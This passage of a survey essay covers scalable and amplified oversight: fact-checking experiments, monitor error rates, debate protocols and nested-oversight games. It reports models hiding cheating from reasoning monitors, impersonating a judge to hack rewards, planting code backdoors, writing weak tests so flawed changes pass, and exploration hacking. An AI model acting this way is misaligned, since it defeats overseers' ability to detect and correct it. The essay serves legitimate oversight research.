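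The 91.3% result may be partly due to practice, because it came from a later round open to people who had already taken part, while the 89.3% result used verdicts from the first round. In a final round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer helped people on the uncertain sentences. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences between people and AI still worked, scoring 90.3%. The team also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which it measured the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

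Three trained raters stand in for the ideal overseer in DeepMind's definition. That is reasonable for checking simple facts, but Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. The evidence display fits the definition well because it helps a person judge a particular sentence. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI fits less well because it allocates human attention across many cases, and the AI alone decided the 1,638 sentences where it was confident.

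Jain, by then at Sampura Research, also led a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including tests of whether people can spot deception and unsafe plans. People voting in groups of three got 62.5% right, and Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so choosing whichever was right on each question would have scored 78.0%, but the researchers could not reliably tell which to choose. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources throughout.

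AI help also made people less likely to correct the AI. When people saw a list of three possible answers, they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet missed, compared with 36.7% without help. The study did not test giving people evidence alone, so it does not show whether the most successful method in DeepMind's experiment would work on these tasks.

### Who uses the name

DeepMind's researchers have used both "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" from the start. The post by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan that explains the new term also lists a "scalable oversight" subteam. A month before that post, Bridgers (2024) gave a talk titled *Scalable Oversight* on giving human raters AI assistance. In a December 2024 post about the fact-checking work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that amplified oversight is "also called" scalable oversight. The full paper by Jain and colleagues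 lists both terms as keywords. It repeats DeepMind's reason for the new name in a footnote, but its discussion recommends a topic for "future Scalable Oversight research". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which DeepMind counts among its work on amplified oversight, uses only the older term when it introduces the problem.

The clearest use of the name outside DeepMind is in the 2026 follow-up, which uses the phrase "amplified (or scalable) oversight". Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote it, but its lead author also helped write the DeepMind paper, so this is weak evidence that the name has spread. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* page lists amplified oversight as one of the company's safety teams, but refers readers to "Scalable Oversight" for the wider field. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026)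 describes debate and similar methods as ways to "amplify" the signal from human judgment, but calls the problem scalable oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute also keeps the older name, "scalable oversight", in its research agenda. The institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* applies the term to tasks where "expertise, cost, or time" limits human evaluation. This recombines the two shortages that DeepMind wanted to separate.

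DeepMind's own description has also changed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that amplified oversight aims to let weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. This wording does not mention an ideal overseer or require the overseer to be human. It covers only training, and the summary discusses monitoring separately. Most of the team's effort now goes into debate experiments that it has not yet published. The summary also says that AI-generated evidence "helps a lot" in fact-checking, but does not mention that the benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice.

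The new wording allows for a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). MONA trains an agent to pursue only the reward for its current step, which the overseer bases partly on how useful the step is likely to be later. Suppose the coding agent could write weak tests on Monday so that a flawed change would pass them on Tuesday. In ordinary training, Tuesday's reward could reinforce writing the weak tests. With MONA it would not, so the agent would have no incentive to write them unless a reviewer mistook them for good ones.

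Shah and Farquhar present MONA as an alternative to amplifying the overseer, and it does not make the reviewers better at noticing the trick. It therefore falls outside the 2025 definition, which concerns the quality of the verdict, but fits the 2026 description, which concerns the agent's incentives.

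## Oversight as evaluation and monitoring of finished systems

Most of the definitions so far treat the overseer's verdict as a training signal, though Shlegeris's also covers verdicts that stop an action. Other researchers use "scalable oversight" mainly to mean checking a system after training, before release or while people are using it.

This usage is at least five years old. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, introduces scalable oversight by noting that designers have limited resources to monitor an AI's actions, which may be too fast or complex for people to follow. But it suggests addressing this with semi-supervised learning, the training method that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. For artificial general intelligence, it offers a test from the AI's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it." This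 test is close to the ideal overseer in DeepMind's definition.

Engels and colleagues measured how well language models check other models, without training any of them. They had the models play four games in which a trusted "Guard" model tries to see through an adversary, the "Houdini". One game involves hidden flaws in code. In all four, the models' performance rose with their general intelligence.

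Others leave monitoring out of the term. Ren and colleagues list what they call dubious intuitive arguments for and against working on scalable oversight. One argument against is that anomaly detectors and monitoring could handle many of the same failures, which makes sense only if monitoring is separate from scalable oversight. Yet one argument in favor is that it is hard to see how else anyone could ensure that a superhuman AI was not writing subtly malicious code, and checking for that sounds like monitoring.

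### Measuring the distance to failure

The research organization Transluce works on checks of this kind. Schwettmann argues that even a model trained to match people's preferences perfectly would need continued measurement, because its success also depends on the people and larger system around it. Schwettmann borrows Richard Cook's principle that running a complex system without failures requires close contact with failure. Operators have to know how close the system is to the point where performance starts to break down, and which changes bring it closer.

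Transluce starts by defining the behavior it is looking for, which is hard because people disagree about what counts as, for example, flattery. Its tool Docent turns an everyday description of the behavior and a large collection of transcripts into a rubric for deciding whether the behavior is present. Human experts can then comment on the rubric. Next, Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train "investigator agents" that find situations in which the behavior occurs. One agent found that a simulated user in distress could lead the model Qwen to encourage self-harm.

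Such behavior is so rare that an investigator would receive no reward on nearly every attempt and so have almost nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore bases the reward on a lower bound for the behavior's probability, which it estimates with help from a separate model. This gives the investigator some credit for getting closer. Transluce also varies features of the situation to see which ones affect the response.

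These steps show when a model fails, but not how often it will fail in real use. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a week. A situation that arises once in a million conversations and makes the model fail half the time causes about 5 failures a week. A situation that arises once in a thousand conversations and makes it fail 1% of the time causes about 100. The common situation causes twenty times as many failures, even though the rare one looks more alarming in a test. Transluce can use real conversations, if it has access to them, to estimate how often situations arise, and it is also building simulated users for this purpose.

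Oversight of this kind succeeds if developers know how often a system fails and in what circumstances. The company with 10,000 code changes a week might learn that most of its agent's flawed changes are edits to old, poorly tested code. It could then have its reviewers check edits to that code, and they would catch more flaws without getting any better at judging a change.

### One judge in two jobs

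A judge can be good enough for training and still fail at monitoring. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and an automated judge correctly classifies 95% of the harmful actions and 95% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful actions but also flags 49,995 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. If each alarm took an hour to check and a company's reviewers had a total of 200 hours a week, they would need almost five years to check them all.

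Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a judge that called every action harmless would be right 99.99% of the time but would catch no harmful actions. For half of its alarms to be real, the judge in the example would have to classify about 99.99% of the harmless actions correctly.

How bad this is depends on how rare the harm is. One in a hundred of the company's changes is flawed, so the same judge would flag 95 flawed changes and 495 sound ones each week. If the reviewers studied a random 200 of these 590, about 32 would be flawed. Reviewers who miss a third of the flaws would stop about 21 of them, compared with one or two if they drew the 200 from all 10,000 changes.

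For rarer harms, developers can pass flagged actions on to further judges, as in DeepMind's tiered monitoring. If every judge is equally good and errs independently of the others, the false alarms fall quickly:

| Judges in sequence | Harmful actions still flagged | Harmless actions still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 49,995 |
| 2 | 90 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 86 | 125 |

After three judges, people would have only 211 alarms to check, though the judges would have missed 14 harmful actions. But judges built from similar models probably share many of their mistakes. If the later judges always agreed with the first, all 49,995 false alarms would remain.

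In training, the same error rate may do little harm. Suppose developers give an agent one point for every action the judge approves. If the errors are random, a harmless action earns 0.95 points on average and a harmful one 0.05. Over many examples, the agent learns to prefer harmless actions, and the errors only slow its learning. Errors in monitoring don't average out like this, because correct verdicts on later actions cannot undo the damage from a harmful action the monitor has let through.

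Systematic errors are different because training can amplify them. Suppose the judge always approves of deleting log files, which makes up 5% of the harmful actions it sees. The judge may still be right about 95% of harmful actions, but deleting a log earns a full point every time. If deleting logs also makes the agent's work look tidier or go faster, deletions will become more common during training and could account for most of the harm by the end. A monitor with the same error would also miss deleted logs, but it would not by itself make the agent delete more of them.

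### When a check becomes a training signal

Training a model against a check can make the check unreliable for evaluation. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a check catches 90 of them. The developers penalize the model whenever the check catches it, and afterward the check catches only 9. The model may now be taking 10 shortcuts, with the check still catching 90% of them, or it may be taking 90 that are harder to detect, with the check catching only 10%. To find out which, the developers need another check that wasn't used in training.

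In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to detect misbehavior. This rule matters a great deal for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reports that one model can catch another cheating on coding tasks by reading this reasoning, even when the monitor is the weaker model. This can work far better than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. With enough training against such a monitor, however, models learn to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning.

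Google saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

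The number of shortcuts the model admitted to probably fell by much less than 61%. The share of shortcuts it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the features of the solutions suggest, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, and the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the model's vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

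### How evaluation results get back into training

Developers cannot keep evaluation wholly separate from training, because they act on the results. They retrain a model that does badly, and if they have several candidates, they release the one that does best. Schwettmann wants developers to use Transluce's measurements to improve other parts of a system, including its reward signals. Leike proposes validating a trained model with a reward model that has generalized from human labels, but even this check would influence training if developers kept retraining until the model passed. Mowshowitz concedes that following the rule is harder than it looks.

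The separation between evaluation and training is therefore a matter of degree, but the difference can be large. Choosing the best of ten candidates conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from the evaluation to the released model. Training on 10,000 pass-or-fail verdicts could convey up to 10,000 bits. Three bits are far too few to teach a model a new way of hiding its shortcuts, but they are enough to select a candidate that already hides them. If one of the ten candidates does this and the evaluation cannot detect it, that candidate may well get the best score.

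A company that retrains its agent after every alarm, until the alarms stop, is slowly training on its monitor. It could use some checks every week to guide training and keep others for a final test before release. But the final test becomes a little less trustworthy each time the agent fails it and the company retrains the agent in response.

### Auditing what people understand

Even reliable automated checks would not show whether anyone at the company still understood what its agents had built. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test this. An auditor from outside the team picks an important contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained. The contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The people responsible must then explain it without help from AI, in a meeting much like a thesis defense. They must thoroughly understand the design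 and how the code behaves, and know the results well. They do not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can.

If they fail, they stop work on the contribution and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. After a pattern of failures, their unit loses its authority to release anything and has to roll back the affected releases.

The audits are meant to be feasible because they cover only a sample. If nobody understood one in five of a company's contributions, auditing ten at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one that nobody understood. Ten audits would be much less likely to find a single flaw that an agent had planted. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify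 automated advice.

An audit checks the overseer and judges the AI system only indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues think this is necessary because a person can supervise, correct and approve an AI system's work without understanding the result. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person has that supervising role.

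### Two claims about research and practice

Like Shlegeris's essay, DeepMind's plan for tiered monitoring counts against Bodkin and colleagues' statement that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. There is also work on where people should direct their attention. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the person oversees at the same step.

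Overman and Bayati prove that, if the designers set the costs and penalties suitably, extra independence that benefits the agent cannot make the person worse off. They tested the idea on simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one language model as the agent and another as the person. The two models learned to concentrate oversight on risky decisions. But the person can't intervene unless the agent asks, so the method depends on an agent that is willing to be checked.

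*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

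The claim about the literature is easier to defend in a narrower form, because these methods help people decide what to look at but do little to help them understand more. Comprehension audits have the same limitation, since they would not cover most of the contributions in a given month.

The second claim is that no frontier lab has a documented case of using scalable oversight protocols in production. If "protocols" means methods such as debate and iterated amplification, the labs' own accounts are consistent with this. DeepMind's July 2026 summary describes its debate work as as-yet-unpublished experiments, and the weaker model that monitored a stronger one in OpenAI's paper was also part of an experiment.

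If the term covers any use of AI to check AI, the claim is wrong, and Bodkin and colleagues' own paper contains some of the evidence. They cite a post in which Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, lists automatic reviews among the company's safeguards for its coding agents. They also quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring after launch and on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. The labs use AI to oversee AI, but there is much less public evidence that they use the methods researchers designed for judging work beyond human ability.

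### "Human oversight" in law

European law uses the similar phrase "human oversight" for something different. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
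- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such output too much;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Another online edition, *Article 14*, gives the starting dates as December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for products covered by Annex I.

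Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns systems in use, so a better training signal would not satisfy it. It requires human overseers, so AI judges alone are not enough, and it applies whether or not the system outperforms those people. Oversight measures must suit the risks, but the article does not specify how many outputs people must check or how many errors they must catch. If one person with a stop button watched a system that took a million actions a day, regulators or courts would have to decide whether that oversight was effective.

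The requirement about over-reliance may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that it is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address over-reliance caused by a system's design or the setting where people use it. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, people relied too much on the AI's verdicts even when they could earn a bonus for accuracy, so reminding people to be careful might not help much either.

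### Usage in international reports

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Overman and Bayati, defines "control" as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. According to the report, people can lose control when an AI's decisions become "too complex or numerous" for them to oversee reliably. This covers shortages in both the quality and quantity of oversight, as does the UK AI Security Institute's use of "scalable oversight".

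*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* places scalable oversight under controlling and evaluating highly capable systems. It defines the field as research on techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones. This definition is closer to the games of Engels and colleagues, whom it cites, than to the 2016 problem of training with few human evaluations. It also warns that these techniques could increase risk if developers use them to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. It says human involvement remains essential, partly because nobody has verified that the AI overseers are themselves aligned, even as developers rapidly expand their use of AI in their own research, including for safety oversight.

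## What would count as solving the problem

The definitions imply different tests of success. Under the 2016 definition, an agent that sees its reward on only a few episodes should learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it. Under the 2022 definition, non-experts should get a model to do a task as well as experts could, without expert help. Weak-to-strong generalization aims for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1. Under DeepMind's amplified oversight, a real overseer should reach the same verdict as an ideal one.

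All four tests compare a result with what better supervision would have produced. Researchers can run them only where they have that better supervision, so they have to argue that success will carry over to work nobody can check. Other tests rely on mathematical proof, what a method rewards, or contests between models.

### Anthropic's result on the PGR scale

Anthropic's 2022 result can be put roughly on the same scale as the weak-to-strong experiments. On MMLU, people scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, and the estimate for experts is 90.0%:

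(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 0.55

The assistant closed a little over half of the gap. The same calculation gives 0.63 for QuALITY.

The comparison is loose, mainly because of the ceiling. PGR uses the score that the same strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. The 90% is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and nobody trained Anthropic's model on correct answers to find its own ceiling. If that ceiling was 80%, the result would be 0.80, and if it was 70%, the result would be 1.42. A result above 1 is possible because people can add their own knowledge and beat the model's ceiling. The result also depends on the starting score. Keeping the 90% ceiling but starting from 65.6%, the model's best score without human help, gives only 0.40.

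Accuracy scores also don't measure whether the non-experts knew when they were right. With the assistant, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but grew from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

### What debate theorems prove

Debate researchers have a stricter standard. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a protocol succeeds if the answering AI is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium of the debate game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy.

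Irving and colleagues illustrate their original theorem with counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. A judge with little time cannot count them. But Alice also has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then divides that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice will lose if she lies, so her best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

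The theorem extends this to every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and leave the question of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie to experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that a judge can oversee a long computation by reading very little of it. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. A computation a thousand times larger adds only 10 bits. This would greatly reduce the shortage of reviewing time that Shlegeris describes, but the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters. It also measures how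 much the judge reads rather than how long the judge takes, and a person may need a long time to decide about a single step.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

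Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. The honest debater shows this with a test and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that it has none below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number, a problem hard enough that widely used encryption has relied on it. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake somewhere.

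Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying that looked honest. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake, so the argument will nearly always look as good as an honest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

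Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that, for a code change, this would mean documenting every piece of the code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if a version that another AI could judge is quite short.

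Prover-estimator debate keeps the arguments short by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden a mistake that neither can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably tell which of his estimates are off. The proof shows that an honest Bob can win on average without using much more computation than Alice.

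The drawback is that Alice may lose even when she is right. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is unstable. If Bob gives each step an independent 99% chance of being correct, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but it is unclear how many important questions have such arguments. Stability also proved hard to define. The paper's first definition led to an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

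At the company, this protocol would tend to block code whose flaws nobody can find. It would also block some sound code, if the only good argument for it was long and delicate.

### How often the judge is right

Most debate experiments use a simpler test and measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to nine tasks, with language models as the debaters and mostly weaker ones as the judges. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters could read the relevant article, judges did clearly better with debate than without any help. On the other tasks, debate helped a little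 or not at all.

One of the 2024 findings matters more for training. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, judges were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, but nobody trained a model on these verdicts.

Later work suggests why the benefit varies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate with an AI critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked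 through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single consultant did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance.

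A gain of 16 points is large for an experiment of this kind, but the judges were still right only about 58% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The result is a good reason to keep studying debate, though an overseer who is wrong on more than four questions in ten has not solved the problem.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a large model through debate. The model solved math problems and learned to criticize its own solutions, and a weaker model judged the exchange. The large model's accuracy stayed near its peak when it was trained with the critic. Without the critic, it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as training went on.

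| Percentage of math problems solved | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7 |
| Model trained on the judge's verdicts alone | 72.6 |
| Model trained through debate | 74.7 |
| Model trained with an answer key | 77.3 |

The paper reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but it measures the gap from the score of the model trained without a critic. Burns and colleagues measure it from the weak supervisor's own score, and on that scale the performance gap recovered is about 0.76 with debate training and 0.56 without it. The more important result is probably that accuracy lasted as training continued, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. The success also depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with words, and the team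 thinks that debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players.

### How much better it pays to tell the truth

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because it depends on how honest the AI already is. They prefer the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

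ASD = log(p) − log(q)

Here, p is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and q is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, ASD is about 0.29. If ASD is zero, the AI gains nothing by telling the truth.

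Their example of what accuracy misses is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. Suppose the company with 10,000 code changes a week adopted it. The agent labels each of its changes "sound" or "flawed", and the company accepts every label. Suppose also the agent is honest and mislabels only 5 of the 100 flawed changes.

The company's accuracy is excellent. It has the right verdict on 99.95% of changes and stops 95 flaws a week, compared with one or two when its reviewers studied a random 200. But its ASD is log(1) − log(1) = 0, because the company would believe a false label as readily as a true one. An agent that wanted to plant a flaw could label the change "sound".

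Conversely, suppose reviewers believe a true label 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. ASD is then about 0.41, higher than in the first example, and the agent has a reason to tell the truth. This might work as a training signal over many examples, but the reviewers would be poor monitors because they would accept four in ten false labels.

In a small test with 100 math questions and one judge model, Sudhir and colleagues found that debate had the highest ASD and that consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help. To measure ASD, researchers have to tell a model to argue for the false answer, and a model that lies on instruction may lie differently from one that has its own reasons to lie. A protocol can also have a positive average ASD while rewarding lies on one question in ten, which would teach the AI to lie on those questions.

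### Winning games against stronger models

Engels and colleagues define scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and they measure success by how often the overseer wins in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In Debate, a judge tries to choose the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a flaw in a program and another tries to spot it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

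"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rates models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning. The paper measures how skill at each oversight game rises with a model's general Elo score, and uses this to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three independent steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed about 51% of the time.

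| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success becomes less likely as the gap widens between the first trusted model and the strongest model it has to control. Nobody ran a full chain of overseers, so these figures are calculated from single games. A judge who chooses at random is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks.

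Even a much higher rate might not be enough. Engels and colleagues point out that if developers repeat the process regularly and any failure is permanent, the chance of staying in control shrinks each time. If each round has a 90% chance of success, it falls below one-half after seven rounds. They compare this with the safety rules for American nuclear reactors, which limit the chance of core damage to less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

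### Success without a human overseer

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined a clean office by what its user would say after inspecting it in detail. In these games, people write the rules but do not judge the results. If weaker models reliably won, that would show that trustworthy oversight can pass up a chain from one model to the next, but not that the first model in the chain judges as people would want. That limit matters little for a planted flaw or a math problem, where the right answer is not in dispute, but much more when the overseer has to decide which of a user's belongings are trash.

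Results with AI judges also may not predict how human judges would do. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but did not consistently help weaker models. Many of the backdoors in the games were obvious to people, so a human overseer might have done better than the models. But Kenton and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. Experiments with AI judges would then be realistic tests of how training works, as well as a cheaper substitute for experiments with people.

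Success at having AI systems oversee other AI systems would answer part of the 2022 question of how to supervise a more capable system. It would answer the 2016 question only if someone had also checked the first overseer's judgments against people's own.

### How much oversight has to achieve

Researchers also disagree about how hard the test should be. Radhakrishnan separates models that work against their overseers from models that do not. If a model is not hostile, its mistakes are accidents, and an overseer who is usually right may be good enough. A hostile model will look for the cases its overseer gets wrong, so the overseer's average accuracy gives little assurance. The company that believes its agent's labels would do very well with a candid agent but would lose to a hostile one at Backdoor Code every time.

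Leike wanted methods that work on models up to four orders of magnitude of compute (10,000 times) beyond human level. This target is ambitious but finite, so a method could meet it and still fail on later models. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments covered a wider range of compute, but none of their models was superhuman. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute wants a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given way. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, breaks down a case based on debate into claims that researchers can work on separately:

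- Every equilibrium of the debate game is honest.
- Training has actually reached an equilibrium.
- The model has not prevented this by avoiding behavior that training would have reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking.
- The model remains safe when people use it many times.

High judge accuracy would not establish any of these claims. The last is especially hard to check, because a model can mislead people through a series of answers that each look reasonable. At the company, 50 individually harmless code changes might together create a way to break in. Pfau said in 2025 that researchers were still far from the theory they would need to rule out exploration hacking.

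*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) develops an argument of this kind. Elasky and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of one narrow prerequisite for it, that debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers tend to treat a safety case as a justification they write after development, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use one to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

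DeepMind's researchers say that even perfect amplified oversight may not ensure that a model is aligned, because goal misgeneralization can occur even when every verdict in training is right. Better oversight may still make bad goals less likely. Kenton and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that models trained on inaccurate rewards can progress from flattery to tampering with the rewards, and suggest that more powerful models might scheme for power.

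The 2026 debate experiment included a small test of whether training incentives can overcome a model's bad intentions. Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems about as well as usual. They call this a relatively mild test. The instruction made the model answer wrongly, so the judge had mistakes to penalize. A model that answered correctly throughout training while waiting for a chance to behave differently would have received full reward.
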